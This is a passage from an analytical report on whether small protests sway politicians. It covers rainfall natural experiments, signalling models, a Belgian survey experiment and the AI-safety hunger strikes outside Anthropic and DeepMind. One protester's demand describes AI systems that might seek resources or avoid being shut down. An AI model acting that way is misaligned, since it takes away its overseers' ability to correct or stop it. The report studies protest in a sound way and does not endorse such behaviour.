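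The direction of these results is easier to believe than their size. Governments conceded something on only about 3 percent of protest days in the first data set and 14 percent in the second, so both estimated drops in the chance of a concession are bigger than the average chance itself. A chance can't fall below zero, but the statistical model doesn't impose that limit. The second result also weakens when the analysis allows more time for a concession, and is no longer statistically significant when it allows a week.

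Butcher and Pinckney's explanation is that governments respond to new information. Everyone expects a big crowd on a Friday, so a government learns nothing from one about the size of its opposition. They contrast Bahrain with Tunisia. Bahrain's protests were enormous for such a small country, but the protesters came largely from the Shia majority, whom the Sunni-dominated government already knew to be against it. In Tunisia, no more than tens of thousands protested in the capital before the president fell in 2011, but they included trade unionists, women's organisations and religious parties, a breadth of opposition that was harder to dismiss. In the preprint *Unsurprising Protests?*, Johansen extends the idea, arguing that autocracies with elections and parliaments know more about their opponents and so can withstand larger protests.

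If this is right, a government might learn more from an unexpected protest by a few dozen people than from a larger one held before every summit. But that goes beyond the evidence. Butcher and Pinckney studied mostly autocracies and quick concessions, and they can't rule out that Friday protests failed for some other reason, such as causing less disruption. They also warn against concluding that larger protests generally do worse, because they measured only the effect of the extra people who turn out on Fridays.

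Their findings don't extend to protests too small to attract press attention, either. Half the protest days in their first data set had about 100 people or fewer, which makes them small by the definition used here, but an international news agency had reported on all of them.

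## What rainfall studies show about the effects of protest

Like the Friday prayers in Butcher and Pinckney's study, rain changes how many people protest for reasons unrelated to politics, and researchers have used it to study several national days of protest in the United States. Their results are probably the best evidence that peaceful protest in a democracy can change votes. The best-known result is that each extra person at the Tea Party rallies of 2009 brought the Republican Party about a dozen extra votes. Because of how the method works, that figure can't simply be multiplied by 30 to estimate the effect of a 30-person picket.

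### How rain can replace an experiment

The cleanest way to measure the effect of protest would be to draw lots among a few hundred towns, hold protests in half of them, and compare the halves afterwards. Nobody has done this. But when a movement calls protests across a whole country for the same day, the weather does something similar. Researchers call this a natural experiment, because chance decides who is exposed to the thing they want to study. The method goes like this:

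1. A movement calls protests in hundreds of places for a date fixed in advance.
2. It rains in some of those places, and fewer people turn out there.
3. Some places are always wetter than others, and wet places may have different politics. Researchers therefore compare places that had the same chance of rain on that date, judging by past weather. Among those, whether it rained on the day itself is close to a coin toss.
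4. Months or years later, the researchers compare votes or opinions in the places that got wet with those in the places that stayed dry.
5. They divide the difference in votes by the difference in turnout. The result is the number of votes that each extra protester brought.

Statisticians call rain an instrument here, meaning something that changes how many people protest and has no other connection to the outcome. The fifth step depends entirely on the assumption that there is no other connection, which is called the exclusion restriction. Suppose rain also keeps reporters away, and the protesters' party loses some votes because there are fewer news stories. The division would attribute those lost votes to the missing protesters, and so overstate each protester's effect. The fourth step would still hold, because fewer stories about the protest are still a consequence of what happened to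 the protest.

The method also measures only the effect of protesters whom rain keeps at home. People who protest in any weather turn out in both wet and dry towns, so comparing the towns can't show what those people achieved.

### The Tea Party rallies of 2009

The Tea Party was a conservative and libertarian movement that formed in early 2009 to oppose the federal government's response to the financial crisis. It held its first big national protest on 15 April, the deadline for filing income tax returns. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people took part.

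Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter*, compared 2,758 American counties. They counted 588 as rainy because at least a tenth of an inch fell there on the day of the April 2009 rallies. They grouped counties by their past chance of rain in April and controlled for population, income, unemployment, race and earlier election results. As a first check, they tested whether rain on the day of the rallies was associated with votes in November 2008. As expected, it was not, since the rain could not have affected an earlier election.

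On average, 0.16 percent of a county's people protested, and rain roughly halved that, lowering it by 0.082 percentage points. In the November 2010 House of Representatives elections, the share of the whole population that voted Republican was 1.04 points higher in the dry counties. For a county of 100,000 people, dry weather therefore meant 82 more protesters and 1,040 more Republican votes, or nearly 13 votes for each additional protester. The published figure, calculated before rounding, is 12.59. Its standard error, which measures uncertainty due to chance, is 4.21, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 21.

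The number of Democratic votes hardly changed, so the rallies seem to have worked mostly by getting people to vote who would otherwise have stayed at home, though they may also have changed some minds. In a survey of about 1,150 people in October 2010, 12 percent strongly supported the Tea Party, and the figure was about 6 points higher in districts where it had not rained on the day of the rallies a year and a half earlier.

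The figure of 12.59 votes per protester also depends on the crowd counts used, which are averages of three sources. If the highest count for each place is used instead, rain kept away about twice as many people, and the same number of votes works out to about six per protester. The paper's nationwide estimate is that the rallies brought Republicans 3.2 to 5.8 million votes, or about seven per protester.

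#### Votes in Congress

Madestam and colleagues also looked at how members of the House voted. The American Conservative Union, a campaign group, picks about two dozen votes a year and scores each member from 0 to 100 for how often they took the conservative side. Members from rainy and dry districts had similar records up to 2008. In 2009, members whose districts had stayed dry scored 1.9 to 2.8 points higher, depending on which members the comparison included. In 2010 they scored 3.2 to 4.3 points higher. The 2010 score covered 24 votes, each worth a little over 4 points, so the rallies seem to have moved the average member by about one vote that year. For comparison, the average Republican and the average Democrat were about 85 points apart.

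That is a small change, and many of the bills would have passed or failed regardless. It is also one of the less robust results, since the 2009 difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers measured rain only within ten miles of each district's centre. The protests may have had a larger effect through retirements. Democratic members from dry districts were about 9 points more likely to stand down before the 2010 election, which suggests that some of them expected to lose.

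#### Why the effect lasted

Madestam and colleagues think a few hours of weather could still matter 18 months later because the rallies brought together strangers who then went on organising. Attendance at the next Tax Day rallies, in 2010, was about twice as high in counties that had been dry on the day of the 2009 rallies. Those counties also had about 13 percent more local organisers, judging by profiles on the movement's websites.

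They gave two reasons to doubt another explanation, that politicians had simply learned from the size of the crowds how conservative their voters were. A politician can see that it is raining and make allowances for a smaller crowd. And if protests in the dry districts had only given their members better information, members elsewhere should have caught up as they learned about their own voters by other means. Instead, the gap in voting records was, if anything, larger in 2010 than in 2009.

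### Rain falls on the neighbours too

A storm rains on many neighbouring counties at once, and neighbouring counties also tend to vote alike and to change their politics at about the same time. Statisticians call this resemblance between nearby places spatial autocorrelation. Because of it, the 2,758 counties can't be treated as independent observations. If the Tax Day rain happened to fall on a region that was already drifting away from the Republicans, the rain would appear to have caused the drift.

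*Spurious Weather Effects* (2015), a working paper, uses simulated data to show that when both rain and the outcome follow regional trends, standard tests can report an effect that does not exist in up to 99 percent of cases. *Historical Weather Reveals Bigger Uncertainty in Rainfall's Effect on Turnout*, a summary of research on American presidential elections, makes a similar point about rain on election day. That research used 73 years of real weather to test how often chance patterns of rain would produce an apparent effect.

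Madestam and colleagues did much the same with a placebo test. They reran their analysis using rain on 627 April days between 1980 and 2008, all with significant rain in at least a tenth of counties, to see how often an effect would appear anyway. Rain in April 1991 could not have influenced a rally in 2009, so any apparent effect must come from the geography of rain and politics.

The main result on turnout held up well, as only 1 percent of the placebo days gave a bigger effect on the number of protesters, in either direction, than the real day did. The figure was 9.1 percent for both the Republican vote and the 2010 voting scores in Congress. The usual threshold is 5 percent, so neither of these results is quite secure on its own, though both figures drop below 4 percent if only placebo days with effects in the expected direction are counted. For the average of all outcomes, 2.9 percent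 of placebo days gave a bigger effect. The evidence that the rallies had some effect is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate, including the 12.59.

### Four other studies

In 2025 Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, reviewed the natural experiments on protest, leaving out laboratory studies in which people read about protests and report their opinions. He found five natural experiments, including the Tea Party study, and describes the other four as follows.

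Daniel Hungerman and Vivek Moorthy (2023) compared places where it rained on 22 April 1970, the day of the first Earth Day demonstrations, with places that stayed dry. In surveys taken between 1977 and 1993, people from the dry places were slightly more favourable to environmental spending. The difference was 0.9 points (standard error 0.53), too uncertain to count for much, but it was 1.67 points (standard error 0.62) among people who had been under 20 at the time. Hungerman and Moorthy also found fewer birth defects in the dry places in the 1980s, which they attributed to less pollution. This is statistically their strongest result and also the hardest to explain. If demonstrations reduced birth defects by changing attitudes and so reducing pollution, both of those effects ought to be easy to see. Yet the effect on attitudes was weak, and only one of the five pollutants, carbon monoxide,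 showed a clear change.

Magdalena Larreboure and Felipe González (2021) studied the Women's March of January 2017, held the day after Donald Trump's first inauguration. Rain did not predict turnout, so the usual method failed, and they used a broader set of weather measures that an algorithm chose for how well they predicted turnout. Better weather for marching raised the vote for women candidates in the 2018 elections by about 2.5 points, for Republicans as well as Democrats. That is about three extra votes per marcher, a quarter of the Tea Party figure. Dickens was wary of the more complicated method, which makes mistakes harder to spot. He also noticed that the paper gave its main estimate as 12.95 in one place and 12.70 in another.

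Bouke Klein Teeselink and Georgios Melios (2021) studied the Black Lives Matter protests that followed the murder of George Floyd in May 2020. In the version Dickens read, a protest by 1 percent of a county's people raised the Democratic share of the county's presidential vote by 3.3 points. Answers to two survey questions about race also moved in the protesters' direction, but both shifts were smaller than their standard errors, so chance could easily explain them.

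**The riots of 1968.** In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow used rainfall in April 1968 to estimate the electoral effect of the riots that broke out in many American cities after Martin Luther King's assassination. He estimated that violent protest reduced the Democratic share of the white vote in that year's presidential election by 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.5. Wasow also found that peaceful civil rights protests helped the Democrats, but he based that finding on comparisons of similar counties rather than on the weather, so reverse causation remains a possible explanation.

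| Protest | Outcome | Estimated effect in points (standard error) | Did rain on other dates "work" too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, April 2009 | Republican share of the vote, 2010 | +1.55 (0.69) | About 9 percent of dates did better |
| Earth Day, April 1970 | Support for environmental spending | +0.90 (0.53) | No |
| Women's March, January 2017 | Women candidates' share of the vote, 2018 | +2.48 (0.64) | Dickens mentions no test |
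| Black Lives Matter, from May 2020 | Democratic share of the vote, 2020 | +2.7 (1.2) | Yes, in six of nine periods |
| Riots, April 1968 | Democratic share of the white vote, 1968 | −5.56 (2.48) | Dickens mentions no test |

Dickens left the Black Lives Matter study out of his main calculations because of the results in the last column. Klein Teeselink and Melios ran their analysis on nine other periods, and in six of them rain had a statistically significant "effect" on the 2020 vote. Rain in the fortnight beginning 29 April, before George Floyd was killed, had nearly the same effect as rain during the protests. The researchers suggest that a wet June often follows a wet May, so earlier rain partly predicts rain during the protests. Dickens thought this might be true but wasn't confident enough to trust the result. His caution seems right, because a method that fails six of nine such tests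 can't distinguish the effect of protest from the effects of other things that vary with the weather.

### The other things that rain does

Mellon (2025), in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, raises a more general objection to using weather as an instrument. He reviewed 289 studies and found 194 variables that researchers had linked to the weather, each a possible violation of the exclusion restriction. He calculates that many of these links are strong enough to overturn published results.

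The objection is stronger because the method is popular. If one researcher uses rain to study voter turnout, another to study harvests and a third to study protest, they can't all be right that rain matters only through the thing they are studying. Two of the Tea Party researchers had also used rain on the Fourth of July to study how celebrating Independence Day affects people's politics.

Heather Sarsons gives an example from research on violence. Many economists had assumed that a lack of rain in farming regions leads to violence by making people poorer. She looked at districts in India downstream of dams, where incomes depend much less on rain. Rain still predicted riots there, so it must have affected them in some way other than through income.

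For protests, the objection covers two worries. The first is that rain changes the protest in ways other than its size, as Madestam and colleagues admit. People who stood in the wet may have gone home less inspired, and newspapers in rainy areas ran about a fifth to a quarter fewer stories that week. If so, the rallies still mattered, but the estimate of votes per protester is wrong. The second worry is that rain changes votes in ways unrelated to protest, which would undermine the whole result.

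The second worry is more plausible for long spells of weather than for a single day. A dry season can ruin a harvest, and a wet month can change people's moods and habits. It is harder to see how one wet day could change a county's vote 18 months later, unless something important happened there that day. So Mellon's objection seems weaker against studies of a single day, such as Earth Day or the Tea Party rallies, than against the Black Lives Matter study, which covered weeks of protests.

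Placebo tests can help address Mellon's objection if they check whether rain on other days in the same weeks also predicts the outcome. If it does, ordinary wet weather may explain the result. The Earth Day study does best on this test. Rain on 22 April 1970 predicted later attitudes and birth defects, and rain on other days did not, so any other explanation would need a reason why that one date was special. The Black Lives Matter study used the same kind of test and failed it. The Tea Party study's 627 placebo dates don't fully address Mellon's objection, because none was later than 2008. Rain in 1991 can show whether regional patterns are producing false results, but it can't show how ordinary rain in April 2009 affected people who never went near a rally.

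### Adding the studies together

Dickens combined the results. He acknowledges an interest in the answer: he gave money to PauseAI US in 2024 and writes that he "would prefer to find that protests work". His review is more critical of the research than that might suggest, and he published his code. He dates the Tea Party election to 2012 instead of 2010, the year Madestam and colleagues give in their abstract, but he uses the right figures.

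His main measure was how far a party's or group's share of the vote rose when 1 percent of the population protested. Only the Tea Party and Women's March studies provided usable figures, and their combined average was 12 points, with a standard error of 4. Adding the Black Lives Matter study back in reduced the average to about 8. He also compared the results for wet and dry places without dividing by turnout. Here he could include Earth Day, using support for environmental spending as a stand-in for votes. The average effect was 1.6 points.

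Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so some rainfall studies that found none may never have been published. To test how much this could matter, Dickens added an imaginary study to the average for each real one, equally precise but with an effect of zero. The effect per 1 percent protesting fell from 12 points to 6.4, and the chance of seeing a result this strong if protests did nothing rose from under 0.3 percent to about 11 percent. The effect from directly comparing wet and dry places fell from 1.6 points to 0.8 but stayed just within the usual 5 percent limit for statistical significance. Dickens says the test is deliberately harsh, and nobody knows whether any such unpublished studies exist, but three or four would be enough to make the evidence look weak.

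The positive result also depends on keeping violent protest separate. When Dickens averaged the 1968 riots with the peaceful protests, the effect was no longer statistically significant. He defends separating them because other kinds of research also find that violence backfires, and the gap between the two kinds of protest in his data is large. That is reasonable, but only one study in the comparison covers violent protest.

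Dickens concluded with 90 percent confidence that protests work in some settings, which seems somewhat high. His average combines votes for Republicans, votes for women of either party and opinions about environmental spending, and there is no strong reason to think one number describes all three. But the results for peaceful protests point in the same direction, and the Tea Party and Earth Day findings held up under serious attempts to find other explanations. It would be surprising if large national protests never changed votes or opinions. Dickens notes that every protest in his review was large, nationwide and American, and that the results may not hold for small or local ones.

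### Why 30 protesters do not bring 380 votes

If each protester brings 12.59 votes, a picket of 30 would bring 378, enough to decide a very close parliamentary seat. The range of 4 to 21 votes per protester gives a total of about 130 to 620, and the Women's March rate of three votes each gives 90.

The local Tea Party events were not especially big, which makes the sum look more reasonable than it is. Average attendance in the 542 counties with a rally was 815, but the standard deviation was 1,506, so a few big cities must have pulled the average up. If attendance was skewed, as crowd sizes commonly are, the typical county had about 400 protesters and perhaps one county in eight had fewer than 100. That is a rough guess from two published numbers, but it would make the typical county's turnout not much bigger than PauseAI UK's march of February 2026.

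The London march did not coincide with protests in 541 other places, as each local Tea Party rally did. The Tea Party turned out about one American in 600. Britain would need about 110,000 AI protesters, spread over the whole country, to match that. People who joined a local Tea Party rally were joining a movement that was on the national news that evening, with websites to sign up to and local groups to attend the following week. The votes came from this combination. The rainfall method estimates what each local protester added to it, but can't show what the same person would have added without the rest.

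The extra votes also depended on supporters having a suitable party to vote for. Tea Party supporters who wanted lower taxes and less government could vote Republican, and the Republicans were out of power with an election 18 months away. A passer-by whom PauseAI persuades outside DeepMind's office has no obvious party to vote for, since none of the large British or American parties proposes to halt AI development, and DeepMind doesn't stand for election. The rainfall studies measure votes because votes are easy to count in every county, and most of the studies don't measure effects on a company's decisions.

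The figure also comes from people who went to a rally because the weather was good. It measures the difference between a rally and a somewhat smaller one or, in many rainy counties, possibly no rally at all, since rain made it less likely that one took place. Those are differences of dozens or hundreds of people. A picket of 30 consists mostly of people who would have come in the rain. Each of them could have more effect than the average Tea Party protester, because they are more committed, or much less, because a crowd of 30 is too small for anyone to notice. The rainfall studies can't show which is true.

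Even for large protests, the Tea Party estimate of 12.59 extra votes per protester can't be applied without limit. At that rate, the 2 to 4.8 million people at the No Kings protests of June 2025 would have produced between 25 and 60 million extra votes, compared with the roughly 77 million Trump received when he won the last presidential election. Either the effect per protester falls as protests grow, or it was unusually high in 2009, or the estimate was too high, and all three may be true.

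The Tea Party study's findings on recruitment may apply better to small groups, because recruitment doesn't need a party or an election. For every 100 extra people who protested in 2009, about 79 more turned up to the rallies a year later and about nine more became local organisers. If the same rates applied to a picket of 30, which is far from certain, it would lead to about 24 more people at the following year's protest and two or three new organisers. PauseAI UK had a core of about 20 volunteers in 2026, so it would notice a gain of that size. It could also count the new people, which it couldn't do with a few hundred extra votes.

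## Numbers and commitment as signals

The rainfall studies estimate a single average effect per extra protester, but a politician looking at a crowd wants to know how many of the people who stayed at home agree with it, and how strongly. She might infer from thirty protesters that thousands are angry or that hardly anyone is, depending on who they are, how much they gave up to come and how many she expected.

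### Lohmann's model

The political scientist Susanne Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, worked out when a leader can learn something from a protest. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Citizens know things the leader doesn't, such as how a policy has affected their own lives.
2. Protesting costs time and money, and sometimes carries risks. If a protest works, everyone who shares the grievance benefits, including those who stayed at home, so most people have a reason to leave it to others. Economists call this the free-rider problem.
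3. Some people with moderate views protest anyway, because the policy matters enough to them and their presence might tip the leader's decision.
4. Some information never reaches the leader. Moderates who don't much care stay at home whatever they know. Some extremists protest whatever they know, to push the leader their way. Others stay at home, hoping that a badly informed leader will make a mistake that suits them.
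5. The leader understands all this. She discounts the turnout for the extremists who would have come anyway, and changes the policy only if the number left passes a critical threshold.

The model depends on protest requiring some sacrifice. If it required none, mildly annoyed people would be as likely to turn up as desperate ones, and observers could learn little from a crowd about how much anyone minded. Social scientists call an act a costly signal when people without real conviction wouldn't make the sacrifice it requires.

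### Why 30 people can tell a leader more than 300

Suppose a mayor has approved a ring road and cut a bus route. A campaign group marches against the road every spring. About 290 members come whatever has happened that year, and about ten other people join them. This year 300 people march. A week later, 30 people gather outside the town hall to complain about the lost bus route. No group asked them to come, and the mayor had expected nobody.

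Suppose she thought beforehand that there was a 20 percent chance of widespread anger about each decision. The road march draws about the same number of people whether or not the town is angry, so a turnout of 300 might have a 10 percent chance if anger is widespread and an 8 percent chance if it isn't. Of 1,000 towns like hers, 200 would be angry and 20 of those would see a march of 300, as would 64 of the 800 calm towns. The march should therefore raise her estimate only from 20 percent to about 24 percent (20 out of 84).

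The bus protest is different because 30 people rarely turn up unprompted in a calm town. If the chance of such a protest is 20 percent in an angry town and 1 percent in a calm one, it would happen in 40 of 200 angry towns and eight of 800 calm ones. Her estimate that the town is angry should rise from 20 percent to 83 percent, because 40 of the 48 towns with such a protest are angry.

How the mayor should treat the 30 people depends on what she expected. If she finds out that a national campaign brought them in by coach, she should treat them much like the road marchers.

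PauseAI's protests usually look more like the road march. A known group calls them, often for a predictable date such as the week before a summit. Most of the people at its San Francisco protest in October 2023 were already acquaintances, so someone who knew the local AI-risk circles well would have counted only about seven newcomers. But a city politician who had never heard of those circles might have learned something from the whole turnout of about 35. A legislator could therefore learn more from a picket than the company being picketed.

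In this model, it also matters whether new kinds of people come. At the February 2026 march, the illustrators worried about their jobs may have told politicians more than the same number of extra PauseAI regulars would have. Butcher and Pinckney explained the Tunisian uprising in the same way.

### Worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment

The sociologist Charles Tilly had a broader list of what makes protesters impressive, usually shortened to WUNC. Worthiness means behaving like people who deserve a hearing, for example by staying peaceful. Unity means agreeing on what they want and showing it with shared banners and chants. Numbers means the size of the crowd. Commitment means readiness to make sacrifices and keep going. Tilly treated these as displays, so appearance matters more than reality.

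If onlookers combine the four signals into one impression of strength, a small group might make up for its size with commitment, and many small groups depend on something like this being true. For example, ten people who stand in the cold every week could impress a politician as much as a few hundred who came once.

Wouters and Walgrave (2017), in *Demonstrating Power*, tested Tilly's claim on 269 Belgian politicians, including 251 members of national and regional parliaments and 12 ministers. They were 65 percent of those contacted, a very high response rate for politicians. Between March and May 2015, interviewers visited the politicians in their offices and showed each of them two invented television news reports. Each report lasted about a minute and covered a demonstration in Brussels for a quicker, clearer and more humane asylum procedure.

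The demand was the same in every report, but other details changed at random:

- **Worthiness.** The protesters were calm, or they broke shop windows and police arrested some of them.
- **Unity.** Everybody had the same message, or some had come to call for peace in Syria.
- **Numbers.** More than 5,000 people came, which the reporter said was more than expected, or about 500 came, which was much less than expected.
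- **Commitment.** The protest was the second in ten days and another would follow within a week, or the protesters had no further plans.

After each report, the politicians rated from 0 to 10 how important the issue seemed to them, how far they agreed with the protesters, and how likely they were to act on it, such as by asking a question in parliament. The table shows how many points each element added. An asterisk marks results that would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time.

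| Element | Importance | Agreement | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthiness | +0.03 | +0.38* | +0.12 |
| Unity | +0.28* | +0.35* | +0.35* |
| Numbers | +0.35* | +0.28* | +0.44* |
| Commitment | +0.18 | +0.11 | +0.16 |

Numbers and unity affected politicians' responses on all three measures, while worthiness affected only their agreement. Commitment had a nearly clear effect on importance and no clear effect on the other two measures. When Wouters and Walgrave split the importance measure into its two questions, commitment made politicians more likely to say they would mention the protest to colleagues. This effect is plausible, but it comes from a follow-up analysis of one question.

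All the effects were modest. A protest with all four elements scored 6.4 for agreement, compared with 5.3 for a protest with none. The politicians' existing views mattered far more. The model predicts an agreement score of 8.59 for the most sympathetic type of politician, a left-wing French-speaking specialist in asylum, and 2.39 for the opposite type. But politicians of all types responded to the four elements in about the same way.

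#### Can commitment make up for numbers?

The published analysis doesn't test whether commitment matters more when a crowd is small, but adding up the separate effects of crowd size and commitment gives a rough estimate. Commitment would recover about half of what a small crowd loses on importance, and less than 40 percent of what it loses on the other two measures. None of the three commitment effects is clearly different from zero, so even these estimates may be too high.

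Unity does much better. It would recover about four-fifths of the loss on importance and on willingness to act, and more than all of the loss on agreement. So 500 people with one clear demand did roughly as well as 5,000 with several. This might be the study's most useful result for small groups, because 30 people can agree more easily than 300. It also suggests a drawback to joint events like the February 2026 march, where speakers and marchers had many different complaints.

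But a crowd of 500 is still five times the upper limit for a small protest, and a single message may help only once a crowd is big enough for politicians to take it seriously. The experiment also mixes size with surprise, since the large crowd was always bigger than expected and the small one always smaller. The results therefore can't show how much of the effect of numbers came from surprise, which is what Lohmann's leader would mainly care about. The test of commitment was also mild. Holding another demonstration next week demands much less of protesters than a ten-year vigil or a hunger strike, and the politicians might have reacted more strongly to either of those, or less favourably.

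Wouters and Walgrave also varied whether Belgian sympathisers marched beside the asylum seekers, and found no significant effect. This is some evidence against the idea that a more varied crowd is a stronger signal to politicians, at least when a news report mentions the variety only in passing.

The politicians also agreed 0.6 points less with whichever report they saw second, a bigger difference than any of the four elements made. Wouters and Walgrave think the second report may have seemed less novel. This result is less encouraging for groups that picket repeatedly, but the politicians watched both reports within minutes, so the same may not happen with pickets a month apart.

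*Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests* (Leuschner, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,003 local politicians that varied how large and peaceful a protest was, and how easily politicians could act on its demand. Peaceful protests got the most responsive reactions, while large ones mostly influenced only a party's agenda. Leuschner argues that politicians respond when they expect their own voters to support the protest. The finding on peaceful protests helps small groups a little, because staying peaceful doesn't take many people, but they still have to convince a politician that her voters support them.

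Daniel Gillion, an American political scientist, puts more weight on persistence. According to The Nation's *How Protest Moves From the Streets Into the Statehouse*, he argues that officials pay attention to protests that are large, last a long time and bring out the police. But he means protests that combine these features, and a monthly picket of 30 people usually has only persistence.

### What it costs the people who come

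LaGina Gause, another political scientist, reports in *The Advantage of Disadvantage* (2022) that legislators respond more to protesters for whom protest is expensive. This fits Lohmann's reasoning. If 30 cleaners each lose a day's pay to stand outside a parliament, the issue must matter a great deal to them, and probably to other cleaners who couldn't afford to come. A protest by 30 people who could attend without losing pay would be weaker evidence of how much the issue matters.

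AI protests have often required little commitment. Several of PauseAI's were on Saturdays. One protester in San Francisco valued everybody's time at $100 an hour or more, but people whose time is worth that much can usually spare an afternoon. An employee who protests against their own AI company risks more, because they could lose their job.

Gause's finding concerns burdens that come from people's circumstances, so it doesn't show that protesters can win attention by making a protest harder for themselves. A legislator knows the cleaners didn't choose to be poor, but she may think that someone who chooses an extreme sacrifice has extreme views, and discount them for it. Commitment may therefore count against protesters in Lohmann's model, even though it counts for them in Tilly's, because a leader learns nothing about anybody else from a person who would protest no matter what.

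### When a small turnout looks like weakness

A policymaker can also learn from who stays at home. In a later model, from Lohmann's *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (1995), people can act for a change, act against it or stay at home, and the policymaker draws conclusions from all three. The presence of 30 people outside a ministry may then be evidence that everyone else is content.

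The mayor's bus protest can illustrate this too. Suppose that posters had been up for a month and the organisers had predicted 300 people, but only 30 came. That turnout might have a 2 percent chance if anger is widespread and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. Her estimate of widespread anger should then fall from 20 percent to about 2 percent, whereas the same 30 people raised it to 83 percent when nobody expected them.

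A small AI protest seems most likely to be read as a sign of weak support when organisers have advertised heavily or when the last protest was bigger. For example, experienced campaigners organised the Irreplaceable walkout of October 2026 nationally, so a politician could reasonably have taken two dozen people outside OpenAI as a poor result, even on a working day. Opinion polls can also make a small turnout look worse. If most voters say they are worried about AI and 30 come out on a Saturday, one explanation is that most of them aren't worried enough to give up an afternoon.

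The favourable reading is more likely when a sudden event brings people out, when nobody expected a protest in that place, or when the people who come don't usually protest, but enough people still have to come. The two people outside DeepMind in 2023 were somewhat unexpected, but two is too few to support that reading, because a city of nine million has at least two people who will protest about almost any issue.

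Politicians may also misjudge what a normal turnout is. Thirty people is a respectable turnout for an American protest, but someone who knows protests mainly from the news will think it is poor. Politicians and companies that want to ignore the protesters have a reason to read a small turnout as a sign of weak support.

Protest groups influence how large a turnout people expect. PauseAI UK's claim that attendance keeps doubling probably helps recruitment, because people like to join something that is growing. But a politician who believes the claim will learn little if the next march is twice the size, and will think the movement is failing if attendance stays the same.

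### The AI hunger strikes

The gap between commitment and numbers is widest in hunger strikes, where one person makes a very large sacrifice. Three hunger strikes have taken place at AI companies' offices.

Guido Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters in September 2025. He delivered a letter asking the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop developing frontier AI. He ended the fast after 30 days, according to Gizmodo's *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (2026). Anthropic continued to develop and release more capable models.

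Michaël Trazzi, who later led Stop the AI Race's marches, began fasting outside Google DeepMind's London office on 5 September 2025 in support of Reichstadter. He was 29 and had worked in AI for three years, mainly on safety research. In his opening statement, reproduced in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025), he asked Demis Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would halt development of frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. A later open letter specified companies in the West and China. Trazzi told Waite, in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’* (2025), that he had looked for something that would make the world better but that Hassabis "might actually do, or agree to, in the next couple of weeks". On the third day Denys Sheremet, who had dropped out of a master's degree in AI, came from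 Amsterdam to join him.

Trazzi said that a close colleague of Hassabis had passed the letter on. Hassabis did not make the statement Trazzi wanted while the two men were outside, and their strike ended before Reichstadter's did. By February 2026 Hassabis had said he would support a pause in principle, which is close to what Trazzi wanted but vaguer than a commitment by the company. There is no good evidence that the strike prompted his statement.

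Elliot Callender began his strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026, four days after the company's shares started trading. He opposes recursive self-improvement. He listed eight conditions and said that any one of them would end the protest, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). Anthropic could meet two of them by itself:

- It could put a warning on all its products under the heading "AI might kill everyone". The text would have to explain, among other things, why AI systems with very different goals might all try to gain resources or avoid being shut down.
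- It could stop all AI research, development and training, and spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.

Two more depend on governments. Countries could ratify a treaty to halt AI development, or the California or federal government could use executive powers to stop recursive self-improvement in the United States. The other four are reasons he might stop even if nobody gave way, including his health declining beyond limits he has set.

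A second protester, Sky Parker, joined Callender for a planned four-day fast, and several other people sat with him on Thanksgiving. Anthropic did not immediately respond when Gizmodo asked for comment. On 2 December, when Pho reported on the strike, Callender was on his tenth day and nobody had met any of his conditions. He had said he might go on for 40 days or more, which would take him into January, and that he planned to protest at OpenAI next.

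#### Samin's objection and Trazzi's reply

Mikhail Samin, who also favours a halt to AI development, criticised the first two hunger strikes while they were under way. He thought a hunger strike could be very powerful if it had a just demand, a wise strategy, a group of supporters, and a target who would either give in or look like a villain for refusing. He believed these strikes didn't meet that standard, and that a few outsiders could not realistically get AI companies to accept such political demands by going hungry. He also asked people not to risk their lives, and to think longer about how a protest was supposed to work.

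Trazzi replied that most of this applied to Reichstadter's strike and not to his own, and Samin agreed. Trazzi's demand was conditional, so DeepMind would have to stop only if its competitors did, and he thought this was a reasonable thing for Hassabis to say, given his earlier public statements about safety. Trazzi also saw his strike as a way to support Reichstadter, and said he probably wouldn't have been outside DeepMind without him.

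Samin then objected to the condition itself. He argued that the other companies would almost certainly never agree to stop unless the American government made them, so a promise to stop if they agreed would change nothing in practice. He would have preferred a demand that the companies ask the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same. Another participant thought the main merit of the demand was that DeepMind could agree to it without losing anything, while campaigners for a pause would gain a useful public statement.

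Samin seems to be right about the direct effect the promise would have had. But a statement can matter without binding anybody, for instance if a minister can quote it to other companies. Trazzi's demand was much easier to accept than Reichstadter's or most of Callender's, yet he didn't get the commitment. This one case doesn't show whether the demand was still too large, the strike was too small, or Hassabis didn't want to make promises to people camped outside his office. Trazzi later made a 22-minute documentary about the strike and still thought the strike had done more good than harm, by then citing mainly press coverage and support from DeepMind employees.

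#### What a fast can tell anyone

Lohmann's leader would learn little about public opinion from any of these strikes, because she would assume that the strikers were among the few people who would have acted anyway. The companies had even less to learn from them. Hassabis had signed a statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus about the same kind of danger that Callender wanted it to warn about on its products.

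Callender was trying to pressure Anthropic through embarrassment more than to inform it. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* quotes him as saying that "it would be bad press" for the company if he had to go 40 days or more. Samin had the same kind of pressure in mind when he said that the target has to look like a villain. It works only if many people hear about the strike and blame the company, and the strength of the striker's feelings doesn't guarantee either.

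Unlike Hassabis or Amodei, a legislator may never have thought about AI. If she hears that a former safety researcher has stopped eating because of it, she may take the danger more seriously, since he presumably knows something about the subject. But his fast doesn't show her how many of her voters agree with him.

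## Which small protests the press reports, and how

Callender's plan to embarrass Anthropic depended on press coverage, and a legislator would probably hear about a safety researcher's fast only through the news. Most small protests never make the news, and those that do may not come across as the organisers hoped. Researchers use "selection bias" for the press's tendency to report some protests and not others, and "description bias" for its tendency to present a protest in a certain light.

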